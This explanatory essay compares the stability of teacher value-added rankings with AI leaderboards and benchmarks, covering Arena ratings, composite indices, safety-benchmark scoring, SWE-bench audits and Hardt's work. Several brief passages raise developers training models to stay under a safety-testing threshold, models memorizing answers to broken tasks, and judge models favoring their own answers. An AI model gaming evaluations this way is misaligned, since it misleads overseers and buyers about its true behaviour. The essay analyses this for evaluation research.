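# How stable are AI model rankings, judged by the evidence on teacher value-added scores

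## How teachers and language models are ranked

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher raised pupils' test scores beyond what the pupils' earlier scores and background predict. American school systems have ranked teachers by such scores for about two decades, and researchers have measured how far the rankings move when the pupils, the test or the year changes. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now ranked on leaderboards, public tables that order models by their score on one or more tests or by users' votes. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), likens benchmarks to rulers in both senses of the word, because they measure models and can dominate the behavior of the whole field.

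Both kinds of ranking use a small sample, such as one class of pupils for a teacher or a few hundred questions for a language model. A different class or set of questions would have produced somewhat different scores.

### Value-added scores

Ranking teachers by their pupils' average test scores mostly reflects which pupils each teacher got. Koretz (2008) argues in *A Measured Approach* that a sensible system holds teachers accountable for what they contribute to pupils' growth, not for what pupils knew on the first day of class. To estimate that contribution, value-added methods predict each pupil's score and credit the teacher with the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

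Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, review many versions of the calculation. Lightly simplified, the basic equation is:

$$Y_{\text{now}} = b_0 + b_1 Y_{\text{last year}} + b_2 X + b_3 S + T + e$$

Here Y is a pupil's test score. X stands for characteristics of the pupil, such as disability, language status or eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunch, and S for characteristics of the class and school. T is the teacher effect, the quantity of interest, and e is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. Statisticians estimate the b's from the records of all the pupils in a district or state. The weight on last year's score, b₁, is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so a pupil who was 10 points ahead of a classmate last year should be 6 to 8 points ahead this year. Some versions fix b₁ at 1, which makes it an equation for score gains.

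The calculation is easiest to follow in two steps. The first predicts every pupil's score without the teacher term, and the second averages the prediction errors for each teacher. Suppose an invented class has five pupils, and the statewide data give a constant of 160 and a weight of 0.7 on last year's score. Suppose also that pupils eligible for subsidized lunch score 10 points lower than otherwise similar pupils, and that classes like this one, where many children have just changed schools, score 4 points lower.

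| Pupil | Last year | Subsidized lunch | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | no | 506 | 518 | +12 |
| Ben | 460 | yes | 468 | 470 | +2 |
| Chloe | 540 | no | 534 | 530 | −4 |
| Dev | 420 | yes | 440 | 458 | +18 |
| Ema | 480 | no | 492 | 494 | +2 |

Ben's predicted score, for example, is 160 + 0.7 × 460 − 10 − 4 = 468. The five differences average 30 / 5 = 6, so the teacher's value-added score is +6, meaning her pupils scored 6 points higher on average than similar pupils elsewhere. A colleague's class might average 530, compared with 494 for this class, and the colleague would still have a value-added score of −3 if the equation had predicted 533.

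If better teachers tend to get more advantaged pupils, the two-step method corrects too much for pupils' backgrounds, because the first step attributes part of the teachers' contribution to background. Estimating everything in one step can correct too little. Koedel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off.

Many districts and researchers also "shrink" the scores, moving each one toward the average teacher's score, with less precise scores moved more. The weight on a teacher's own result is the variance of true differences between teachers, divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of her estimate. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. In the invented class, the squared standard error is about 16. If the variance between teachers is also 16, the weight is one half, and the published score drops from +6 to +3.

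A teacher's value-added score is always relative to other teachers. *Value-Added Modeling for Teacher Effectiveness* (2012), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the comparison may be with the average teacher in the school, the district or the state, and that the choice of background factors changes how much achievement is credited to the teacher. It adds that the score does not show why a teacher is effective. Principals also do not assign pupils to teachers at random, so anything the equation leaves out may affect the teacher's score.

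American districts adopted these methods partly because their existing evaluations hardly distinguished one teacher from another. In 2009 the nonprofit TNTP found that 99 percent of teachers were rated "satisfactory", according to Education Week's *Are States Changing Course on Teacher Evaluation?*, and around then the Gates Foundation began spending millions of dollars on studies of teacher quality. Late that year the Obama administration opened Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition among states. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing, the competition's rules called for teacher evaluations based "in significant part" on pupils' growth, though no federal program specifically required value-added modeling. The number of states requiring growth data in evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, then fell to 34 in a later count reported by Education Week (2019).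 Some districts paid and dismissed teachers based on their scores.

### Three kinds of leaderboard

The simplest leaderboards rank models by the share of test items they get right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, uses several benchmarks scored this way. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 open-answer questions, and a separate language model checks whether each answer means the same as the reference answer. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must carry out in a computer terminal, and an automatic test suite checks whether it succeeded. For tasks like these, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and turns its output into actions.

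Models can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the company runs each Terminal-Bench task three times and averages the results. If a model solves 40 tasks on all three attempts, 10 tasks on only one attempt and the other 16 on none, it has 130 successes in 198 attempts and scores 66 percent.

Many requests have no single right answer, and for these, leaderboards rely on users' votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known site of this kind, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, on more than 50 models.

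Raw win rates would not rank these models fairly, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The site therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its coefficient ξ, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two coefficients:

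$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives an equivalent form. If each model has a coefficient ξ and a strength π = e^ξ, then A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Two models with equal coefficients each win half the time, and a model whose coefficient is 0.4 higher than its opponent's wins about 60 percent of votes.

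A computer fits the formula by finding the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. The fitted coefficients also yield predictions for pairs that have never met. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, A should beat C about 69 percent of the time. Real voters may not behave this way, and a formula with one number per model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, to collect more votes where the order is most uncertain, and corrects for this by giving votes on those pairs less weight. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the site normally multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 for display. This makes them look like chess ratings without changing the order of the models.

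Votes are a sample too, so each rating comes with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the votes reasonably well. Arena now publishes both a raw rank, which orders the ratings, and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place consistent with the intervals. Suppose model A's interval runs from 1494 to 1506, B's from 1489 to 1501 and C's from 1475 to 1485. A has raw rank 1 and B has raw rank 2, but their intervals overlap, so both have a spread of 1 to 2 and Arena counts them as tied. C is third on both measures.

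A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. As of November 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index draws on nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Raschka's public gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. The total depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge work counted for 40 percent and the other categories for 20 percent each, the same results would total 29.0.

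Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its index. It lists nine versions between January and November 2026, and version 5.0 dropped four tests and added three. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives a confidence interval for each model's score.

### How a safety benchmark produces a score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, meant to measure how often a model behaves harmfully or improperly. The tester sends every prompt to the model, and a judge, which may be a person or another language model, compares each response with a rubric, a written description of what counts as harmful. If the judge gives grades instead of a yes or no, the tester also needs a threshold above which a response counts as a failure. The judge, rubric and threshold make up the scorer, and the score is usually the share of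 prompts on which the model failed.

Each part of the scorer can change the order of the models. For example, suppose a judge grades each model's responses to 200 prompts for harm, from 1 to 5. Model A gets 180 responses graded 1, 14 graded 3 and 6 graded 5. Model B gets 188 graded 1, 2 graded 3 and 10 graded 5. If grades of 3 and above count as failures, A fails on 10 percent of prompts and B on 6 percent, so B looks safer. If only a grade of 5 counts, A fails on 3 percent and B on 5 percent, so A looks safer, even though the responses are the same.

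Some tests penalize improper conduct in the same score that measures ability. AutomationBench-AA, one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, has 657 office tasks in simulated business software. Each task has objectives the model must achieve and may also have guardrails, which are conditions it must not break. A model that meets nine of ten objectives gets 90 percent for the task, but it gets zero if it breaks a single guardrail. A low headline score can therefore mean either that a model is incapable or that it is capable but careless.

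When a language model does the judging, the choice of judge matters too. For one of its tests, Artificial Analysis uses three judge models from different developers to limit any bias toward models from a judge's own family, and it always sends a given rubric check to the same judge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that when it replaced several of its graders in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed "largely consistent".

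### Terms for how rankings move

*Sampling error* is the part of a score that depends on which pupils or test items happened to be drawn. If Dev had been in another class, the invented teacher's score would have been +3 instead of +6, even though her teaching was the same. As a teacher quoted by Koretz put it, "there are good crops and bad crops." Likewise, on a 66-task benchmark, replacing one task that a model always solves with one that it never solves lowers the model's score by 1.5 percentage points. Koretz uses "sampling error" only for the draw of pupils and treats the draw of items as measurement error, but the two work alike, so one term is enough for comparing the fields.

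*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between the teachers or models being ranked. *Stability* is the share that persists from one year, or one round of testing, to the next. *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) defines both by splitting the variance of teachers' scores into three parts: a persistent part (P), a real part that does not last beyond the year (C), and sampling error (E).

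$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{P + C}{P + C + E} \qquad \text{Stability} = \frac{P}{P + C + E}$$

The passing part, C, covers things like a disruptive pupil, good chemistry within a class, or a test that happened to match what the teacher had emphasized. Suppose P is 10, C is 6 and E is 16. Reliability is then (10 + 6)/32, or 0.5, and stability is 10/32, or about 0.3. McCaffrey and colleagues calculate that if teachers are ranked in fifths and stability is 0.3, about 10 percent of those in one extreme fifth would be in the opposite extreme fifth a year later, and only about a third would stay where they were. At a stability of 0.7, about 1 percent would move from one extreme fifth to the other.

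Reliability also depends on how much the teachers or models being ranked differ in ability. For example, a benchmark with an error variance of 4 has a reliability of 0.96 for models of very mixed ability, with a true variance of 100. The same benchmark has a reliability of only 0.5 for a handful of leading models with a true variance of 4. A reliable measure can still be biased. Koretz uses bathroom scales to distinguish bias from error. A scale has error if its readings vary around the correct weight, and bias if it always reads too low. Repeated weighing will not reveal the bias.

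A *rank reversal* occurs when repeating or changing a measurement changes which of two teachers or models ranks higher. Koretz imagines testing job applicants' vocabulary with 40 words, then replacing "feckless" with the equally hard "parsimonious". The average score hardly changes, but two applicants who each know a different one of those words can switch places.

*Confounding* means crediting a teacher or model with a difference that something else caused. Koretz recalls that many parents in his children's neighborhood hired tutors or retaught lessons at home, and the schools got some of the credit. Similarly, the style of a model's answers can affect its rating. When Arena adjusted its 2024 ratings for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes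 a rival vote-based leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

Confounding can inflate a ranking's stability. McCaffrey and colleagues give the extreme example of ranking teachers by raw class averages. Because the same teachers tend to get similar pupils every year, the ranking would barely change, but it would be a poor measure of teaching.

### How the two fields line up

Little published work compares teacher rankings with model rankings directly, so the pairs below are an inference from how each system works.

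| Ranking teachers | Ranking models | How well the pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Model | Well: this is what the ranking puts in order |
| Pupil | Test item | **Does not match:** teachers get different pupils, but all models can get the same items |
| School year | New round of testing | Partly: a teacher may change over a year, while a fixed version of a model changes only if its developer alters it |
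| State test | Benchmark | Well: each samples a much larger body of skills |
| School | Scaffold | Partly: each can help or hinder, but a tester can move a model to another scaffold in an afternoon |

The difference in the second row favors the models. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, so if a benchmark contains unusually hard questions, every model gets them, and much of their effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Two teachers' classes have no pupils in common, so the difference between their scores includes the chance variation from both classes. Sharing the same test conditions also means that a leaderboard doesn't need to adjust for last year's scores or background, because there are no differences in intake to correct for.

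Vote-based leaderboards fall somewhere in between. Each model on Arena answers prompts that visitors type, so two models rarely answer the same set, much as two teachers never teach the same class. But a sampling rule picks the models for each vote without any information about the visitor's prompt, whereas a principal who assigns pupils to a teacher usually knows both.

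## The case against and the case for deciding by noisy rankings

Critics and defenders of value-added scores agree that the scores are noisy. Critics conclude that the scores should count for little when a school decides whom to promote or dismiss. Defenders answer that schools have to make these decisions anyway, and that their other information is worse. A similar argument has begun over AI leaderboards, but the comparisons between the two debates are again inferences.

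### Critics of teacher rankings

In 2010, while states were competing for Race to the Top money, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published *Problems with the use of student test scores to evaluate teachers*, a briefing paper in which Baker, Barton and eight other education researchers argue against relying on test scores. They accept that American schools evaluate teachers poorly and that value-added scores are fairer than raw class averages, but they want the scores to be only a "modest part" of the evidence about a teacher. They call it unwise to give test scores as much as half the weight, as some states were planning to do.

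One of their reasons is that the scores change a lot from year to year. Most people expect a teacher's quality to change little in a year, so when the score changes a lot, Baker and colleagues suspect that the score reflects something other than the teacher. If pupils learn to write essays in history class, for example, their English teacher may get the credit. Pupils from poor families also fall behind other pupils over the summer, which comes between one spring test and the next.

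Baker and colleagues also worry about how people respond when a score carries rewards and penalties. When governments in the United States and Britain tried to rank heart surgeons by their patients' survival, they gave surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients. When the US Department of Labor rewarded local offices for finding people jobs, counselors shifted toward quick placements in unskilled work and toward clients who could have found jobs on their own. Baker and colleagues expect some teachers to respond similarly, by avoiding the neediest pupils and drilling the topics that usually come up on the test.

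They reject a popular compromise for the same reason. Under this compromise, a low score decides nothing by itself but triggers a closer look. The test score alone still determines who gets that closer look, so a teacher who wants to avoid it still has to teach to the test. By the time anyone visits the classroom, the test has already distorted the teaching. The objection seems to apply to AI too. If a benchmark decides which models get closer safety testing, developers have a reason to train their models to stay under the threshold.

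Baker and colleagues doubt that dismissing teachers based on their scores would help pupils. They see no strong evidence that the dismissed teachers would be the weakest, or that the replacements would be better. They also expect districts to lose in arbitration or in court, once experts testify about how unreliable the scores are. They prefer evaluations in which trained supervisors and fellow teachers observe lessons and look at samples of pupils' work, with test results in a supporting role.

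The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) takes no position on particular uses of the scores, but the association says anyone who publishes them should report the precision of every score, explain the model's assumptions and limits, and check how much the results change under a different model. It adds that more years of data reduce chance error but not a model's bias against teachers of certain kinds of pupils.

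The statisticians also cite the lesson from industrial quality control that reacting to random variation can make a system worse. Suppose a machine fills bags with a random error around the right weight, and after each bag the operator adjusts the setting to offset the last error. Each bag's weight is then off by its own random error minus the previous bag's random error, which doubles the variance. A school that changes its staffing after every year's scores may be doing something similar.

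According to the association, most studies find that teachers account for 1 to 14 percent of the variation in pupils' test scores. It cautions that this does not mean teachers have little effect, and the arithmetic supports that caution. Measured in pupil standard deviations, the standard deviation of teacher effects (the usual measure of their spread) is the square root of teachers' share of the variance. At 1 percent, a teacher who is one standard deviation better than average therefore raises pupils' scores by 0.1 of a pupil standard deviation. *Assessing the Potential of Using Value-Added Estimates of Teacher Job Performance* (Goldhaber and Hansen, 2009) cites research that found an effect of this size comparable to that of cutting a class by 10 to 13 pupils.

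Opponents of value-added scores often cite the statisticians' statement as support for giving the scores no role in accountability, a reading that the Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputes. The American Educational Research Association went further than the statisticians. In its announcement, AERA (2015) cautioned against using value-added models for high-stakes decisions about educators and set eight technical requirements. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, who contributed to an early draft, quotes them in NEPC's *Just Released*. In shortened form:

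1. Use only tests that meet professional standards and cover what the teachers actually teach, for the full range of pupils in their classes.
2. Give separate evidence for every claim that the scores are meant to support.
3. Use several years of data and enough pupils, and report the uncertainty.
4. Use tests that are comparable over time, and generally avoid calculating scores across a change of test.
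5. Don't calculate scores for grades or subjects that lack a standardized test of demonstrated quality.
6. Never use the scores alone.
7. Keep monitoring the system, including its unintended effects.
8. Publish the error in scores and ratings and, if there are cutoffs, how accurately they classify teachers.

AERA said that any "material departure" from its list of requirements should rule out using the scores, and cautioned that most evaluations could not meet them. Mathematica's blog post *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016) countered that most value-added models in use already met the requirements easily. The disagreement may be about how strictly to read the list. Many districts could supply several years of data, but separate evidence for every claim would be harder to provide.

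### Audits before trusting a leaderboard

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes one rule for AI: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." He is concerned with buyers, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70%" in a sales presentation, concludes that the model can sort and fix bugs, and reorganizes a team around it.

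His main example is SWE-bench, a family of coding tests. A model gets a real bug report or change request from an open-source project and writes a patch, which counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for broken tasks. In February 2026 the company advised against using it to judge the strongest models. Some correct patches failed the tests over a detail that wasn't in the task description, such as the name of a helper function. Other tests checked for behavior that nobody had asked for. The tasks were also public, so the answers might have been in the models' training data.

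OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and withdrew that recommendation five months later. It had audited the public part of the benchmark, with five software engineers reviewing each suspicious task, and found about 30 percent of the tasks broken. Scores on that part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have memorized the answers or guessed the unstated requirements, or some tests may have been too lenient.

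Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which hidden details the tests require, what the developers did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he wants a second score for that part. He would hold companies' private benchmarks to the same standard. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on its own "Expert-SWE" test without disclosing what it contained or how anyone had checked it.

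Ganhotra's rule resembles AERA's list in requiring published evidence before anyone relies on a number, but it is less strict. A benchmark with many broken tasks could satisfy the rule if its makers disclosed them, whereas AERA's requirements are conditions for using the scores at all.

Broken tasks also distort scores more than rankings. Suppose model A can solve 90 percent of sound tasks and model B 80 percent, and 30 percent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass. A scores 63 percent and B scores 56, so both scores are far too low but the order is right. But if B has memorized the answers to half of the broken tasks, it scores 71 percent and ranks above A. A buyer who only wants the better model therefore needs to know whether the flaws affect some models more than others.

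### Defenders of teacher rankings

In November 2010 the Brookings Institution published *Evaluating Teachers*, a defense of value-added scores by six researchers (Glazerman, Loeb and colleagues, 2010). The Hechinger Report, in *New Brookings report from scholars in favor of value added measures*, described it as in some ways a direct reply to the Economic Policy Institute paper. Earlier that year the Los Angeles Times had used value-added scores to name the best and worst teachers in the city's elementary schools. The researchers start by separating the information from its uses, arguing that one can object to publishing names and still want principals to see the scores.

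Any yes-or-no decision based on an imperfect score produces two kinds of error: false fails, which reject people who should have been approved, and false passes, which approve people who should have been rejected. Raising the score required for tenure produces more false fails and fewer false passes. Glazerman and colleagues complain that critics dwell on the false fails, which hurt teachers, and neglect the false passes, which hurt pupils. A district that rates 99 percent of its teachers satisfactory has almost no false fails, but it passes nearly every ineffective teacher. They argue that a system with a fairly high rate of false fails could still be better for pupils.

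They also compare value-added scores with measures that people already use for important decisions. The comparisons use correlations, where 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative value means that one measure falls as the other rises.

| Measure | What it is compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's value-added score | Same teacher, next year | 0.30 to 0.40 in most studies |
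| SAT, a college admission test | First-year college grades | 0.35 |
| Baseball batting average | Same player, next season | 0.36 |
| Output in highly complex jobs | Same worker, next year | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Surgical and medical death rates | Same provider, next year | Below 0.5 for most conditions |

The SAT row compares a test with a different outcome, while the other rows compare a measure with a repeat of itself. In a repeat, both scores contain chance error, which makes the measure look weaker than it is. If two years of value-added scores correlate at 0.35, and the temporary and chance parts of the scores are unrelated from year to year, a single year's score correlates at about 0.59 (the square root of 0.35) with the part that persists. This supports the defenders, but the persistent part may include a bias that favors the same teachers every year, and the table can't rule that out.

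The two sides draw opposite lessons from surgeons' patient death rates. Glazerman and colleagues point out that patients and insurers use these rates because they predict outcomes better than the other available measures. Baker and colleagues respond that the rates gave surgeons a reason to refuse some patients. Both can be right, since a measure can predict well and still change behavior for the worse. Baker and colleagues also reject the comparison with business, where they say managers judge professional staff mostly by qualitative reviews and use numbers sparingly.

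The most practical part of the Brookings case concerns layoffs. Glazerman and colleagues describe a simulation, using data on fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in New York City, in which researchers cut enough positions to save 5 percent of the budget. Laying off the newest teachers removed people across the range of effectiveness, while using value-added scores removed the least effective, and using principals' ratings gave results in between. However, the simulation measured effectiveness by pupils' test gains, which favors value-added scores over methods based on anything else. Glazerman and colleagues claim the scores are superior only "if student test achievement is the outcome", and they don't want schools to use the scores alone.

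Five years later, Dan Goldhaber, one of the six, and Michael Hansen made a similar argument in Brookings' *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures*. AERA had called classroom observation and peer review "promising alternatives". Hansen and Goldhaber replied that AERA cited no evidence for this, and that the available research found these methods less predictive of pupils' test results. Matthew Di Carlo writes in NEPC's *A Few Points About the Instability of Value-Added Estimates* that careful classroom observations are also only modestly stable, and can vary a good deal with the observer.

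### How many new teachers to dismiss

*Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) examines how selective a school should be if it does use the scores. Its online appendix, *A Simple Model of Searching for an Effective Teacher*, adapts a theory of how workers look for jobs. In the model, a principal can learn little about applicants before hiring them, so she hires people and uses their results, a noisy signal, to decide whom to keep. If she dismisses someone, she has to hire another beginner, who may be no better.

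Staiger and Rockoff recommend that schools screen less at hiring, observe teachers for their first few years and keep only the highest performers, even though the signal of their performance is weak. They describe this conclusion as strikingly different from current practice.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose new teachers' true effects on test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and beginners' pupils score 5 points lower in the first year because of the teacher's inexperience. The principal sees one year of scores and keeps a share k of the beginners, those with the best results. The ones she keeps teach for another nine years. Averaged over all years of teaching, the teachers' effect is:

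$$\text{average effect} = \frac{9\,s\,\varphi(z) - 5}{1 + 9k}$$

Here, s is 10 times the square root of the scores' reliability, z is the cutoff that leaves a share k of a bell curve above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The numerator is what the kept teachers contribute over nine years minus the loss from the beginner's year. The denominator is the number of years of teaching per person hired.

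| Beginners dismissed | Average effect if reliability is 0.4 | Average effect if reliability is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 percent | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 50 percent | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| 75 percent | +4.0 | +2.4 |
| 90 percent | +2.6 | +1.1 |

Halving the reliability removes about a third of the possible gain, but in both columns the best choice is still to dismiss roughly three-quarters of beginners. This is because a false pass, which means nine years with a weaker teacher, is much worse than a false fail, which means hiring one more beginner.

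With a reliability of 0.4 and three-quarters of beginning teachers dismissed, more than half of the beginners who were truly better than average would lose their jobs. The case for the policy also depends on assumptions that the critics dispute. The calculation assumes that scores remain as informative once jobs depend on them, and that the supply of equally good recruits is unlimited. But people may avoid a profession that dismisses most of its beginners. Glazerman and colleagues acknowledge that a district could run out of replacements, and Baker and colleagues think unreliable ratings would drive capable people away.

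### Whether early scores predict later results

The case for selecting teachers early also depends on whether their first scores help predict their performance over the rest of their careers. Goldhaber and Hansen studied this with 11 years of North Carolina records covering 19,586 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers. For 556 of them, the records included at least two years before they became eligible for tenure and at least one year after they received it.

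Goldhaber and Hansen found that teachers' earlier value-added scores helped to predict their later pupils' test results, even after a gap of several years. This held after accounting for the pupils' characteristics and the teachers' qualifications. The differences between teachers also showed little sign of shrinking with experience, so weak beginners don't seem to simply catch up.

Their explanation modifies McCaffrey and colleagues' split of score variance into persistent (P), passing (C) and sampling-error (E) parts. Instead of vanishing after a year, the passing part fades gradually, as the benefit of a training course might. If a fraction f of it survives each year, the correlation between scores n years apart is:

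$$\text{correlation} = \frac{P + f^{\,n} C}{P + C + E}$$

In the earlier example (P = 10, C = 6, E = 16), with f set at one half, the correlation is 0.41 after one year and 0.32 after five. It never falls below 0.31, the contribution of the persistent part. In the North Carolina records, a teacher's three-year average predicted their score five years later better than a single year's score predicted the next year's.

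Goldhaber and Hansen also discuss an earlier estimate by McCaffrey and colleagues of what a tenure rule could achieve. If districts knew teachers' true effectiveness and denied tenure to the bottom 40 percent, the average effectiveness of the workforce would rise by about 4 percent of a pupil standard deviation. If they used a two-year average of noisy scores instead, it would rise by about 3 percent. A defender can say that noise removes only a quarter of the benefit. A critic can reply that the benefit is small even with perfect information, which was McCaffrey and colleagues' view.

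The prediction results may partly reflect how pupils are assigned. If principals give a teacher the same kind of pupils every year, and the model doesn't fully adjust for it, her early scores will predict her later ones because her pupils are similar, not because of her teaching. Goldhaber and Hansen therefore repeated the analysis in settings where this problem should be milder, such as schools with a new principal and schools that seemed to assign pupils to classes randomly.

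### Hardt's defense of benchmark rankings

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist Quanta Magazine interviewed in October 2026, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* he concedes most of the case against them, including that they encourage gaming, reward narrow research and reproduce biases. They also break a basic rule of statistics, which is to train a model on one set of data and test it on another that nobody has looked at. Researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. This should have made the scores meaningless, but the field made enormous progress by following them.

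Hardt's explanation is that model rankings stayed stable even when scores did not. His main evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when researchers competed on a large collection of labeled photographs called ImageNet. A model's accuracy often changed a lot on a different set of photographs, but the better of two models usually stayed better. Popular models ranked in largely the same order as on ImageNet even on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Researchers then built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but differed from it as much as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

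This is good evidence that a ranking can hold up under intense competition, but ImageNet rankings mostly guided research. A lab that adopted the second-best design lost some time but could switch later. A regulator who approves the wrong model may not be able to undo the harm, and so may need a more reliable ranking than the lab did.

Hardt also doubts that the old stability extends to language models, partly because ImageNet competitors all trained on the same data, while companies now train on their own mixtures of internet text. Outsiders don't know how much of that text resembles the test. He compares this to choosing between a better student who didn't prepare for the exam and a worse one who crammed. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) recommends making this a standard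 part of benchmarking. This approach would suit a company that plans to train a model further for its own use, but for a company that will use the model as sold, the extra training may hide a difference that matters.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Hardt treats the tasks as voters and draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of elections, which shows that there is no perfect way to combine rankings. The more varied the tasks, the more the result depends on irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank, and model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two.

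| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before C joins** | | | |
| A | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| **After C joins** | | | |
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

Adding C, the worst model overall, puts B ahead of A, although neither A nor B has changed. An index that averages scores instead of ranks avoids this particular reversal.

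Hardt's last problem is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Other models can serve as judges, but they tend to favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgments. But when the model being judged is at least as good as the judge, Hardt reports that even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

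### The facts in dispute

The two sides in education disagree less about policy than they seem to, and much of their remaining disagreement is about facts. Baker and colleagues would give value-added scores a modest role, and Glazerman and colleagues would not use them alone. Hansen and Goldhaber knew of no district or state where the scores counted for more than half of a high-stakes decision.

If most of the movement in ranks comes from sampling error, more data will reduce it. A teacher's next class takes another year, whereas a tester can often run a model on more questions the same day, so on this point deciding by rankings should be easier to defend for models than for teachers. If the movement reflects real but temporary changes, more data from the same year won't help a school predict the next year's ranks.

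Hardt's defense requires models to stay in the same order when the test changes. Image models did, but *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* notes that different benchmarks generally rank language models in contradictory ways. The American Statistical Association warns that changing the test can also substantially change teachers' ranks.

Confounding gives undeserved credit both to Hardt's student who crammed for the test and to the teacher with favorable pupils. The important questions are how large that credit is compared with the real differences and whether testers can remove it.

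The American Statistical Association points out that the studies showing that value-added scores predict later results took place in districts where little depended on the scores. The scores may predict less well once jobs are at risk. Developers, by contrast, have competed over AI benchmarks from the start. ImageNet supported real improvements through nearly a decade of competition, while OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted five months.

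Staiger and Rockoff's argument works because a mistaken dismissal does pupils little harm if a similar recruit is available. Much the same is true of a company choosing among several similar language models, which loses little by rejecting a good one. The balance may be very different for a safety certification, because a false pass could expose many people to a harmful model, while a false fail delays a useful product. How reliable a ranking needs to be therefore depends on the harm each kind of error would do in the decision at hand.

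## The view that reliability depends on the claim

A third view is that a ranking's reliability depends on the claim it is used to support, whereas critics and defenders of teacher rankings both argue as if a ranking had a single level of reliability. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) took this third view of leaderboards for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, they found that the same test results can rank complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) very reliably but rank the underlying models poorly.

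### Two rankings from one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds, or harnesses, that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to run the benchmark. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a developer built for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

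The choice of harness changed the order of two leading models released in November 2026:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
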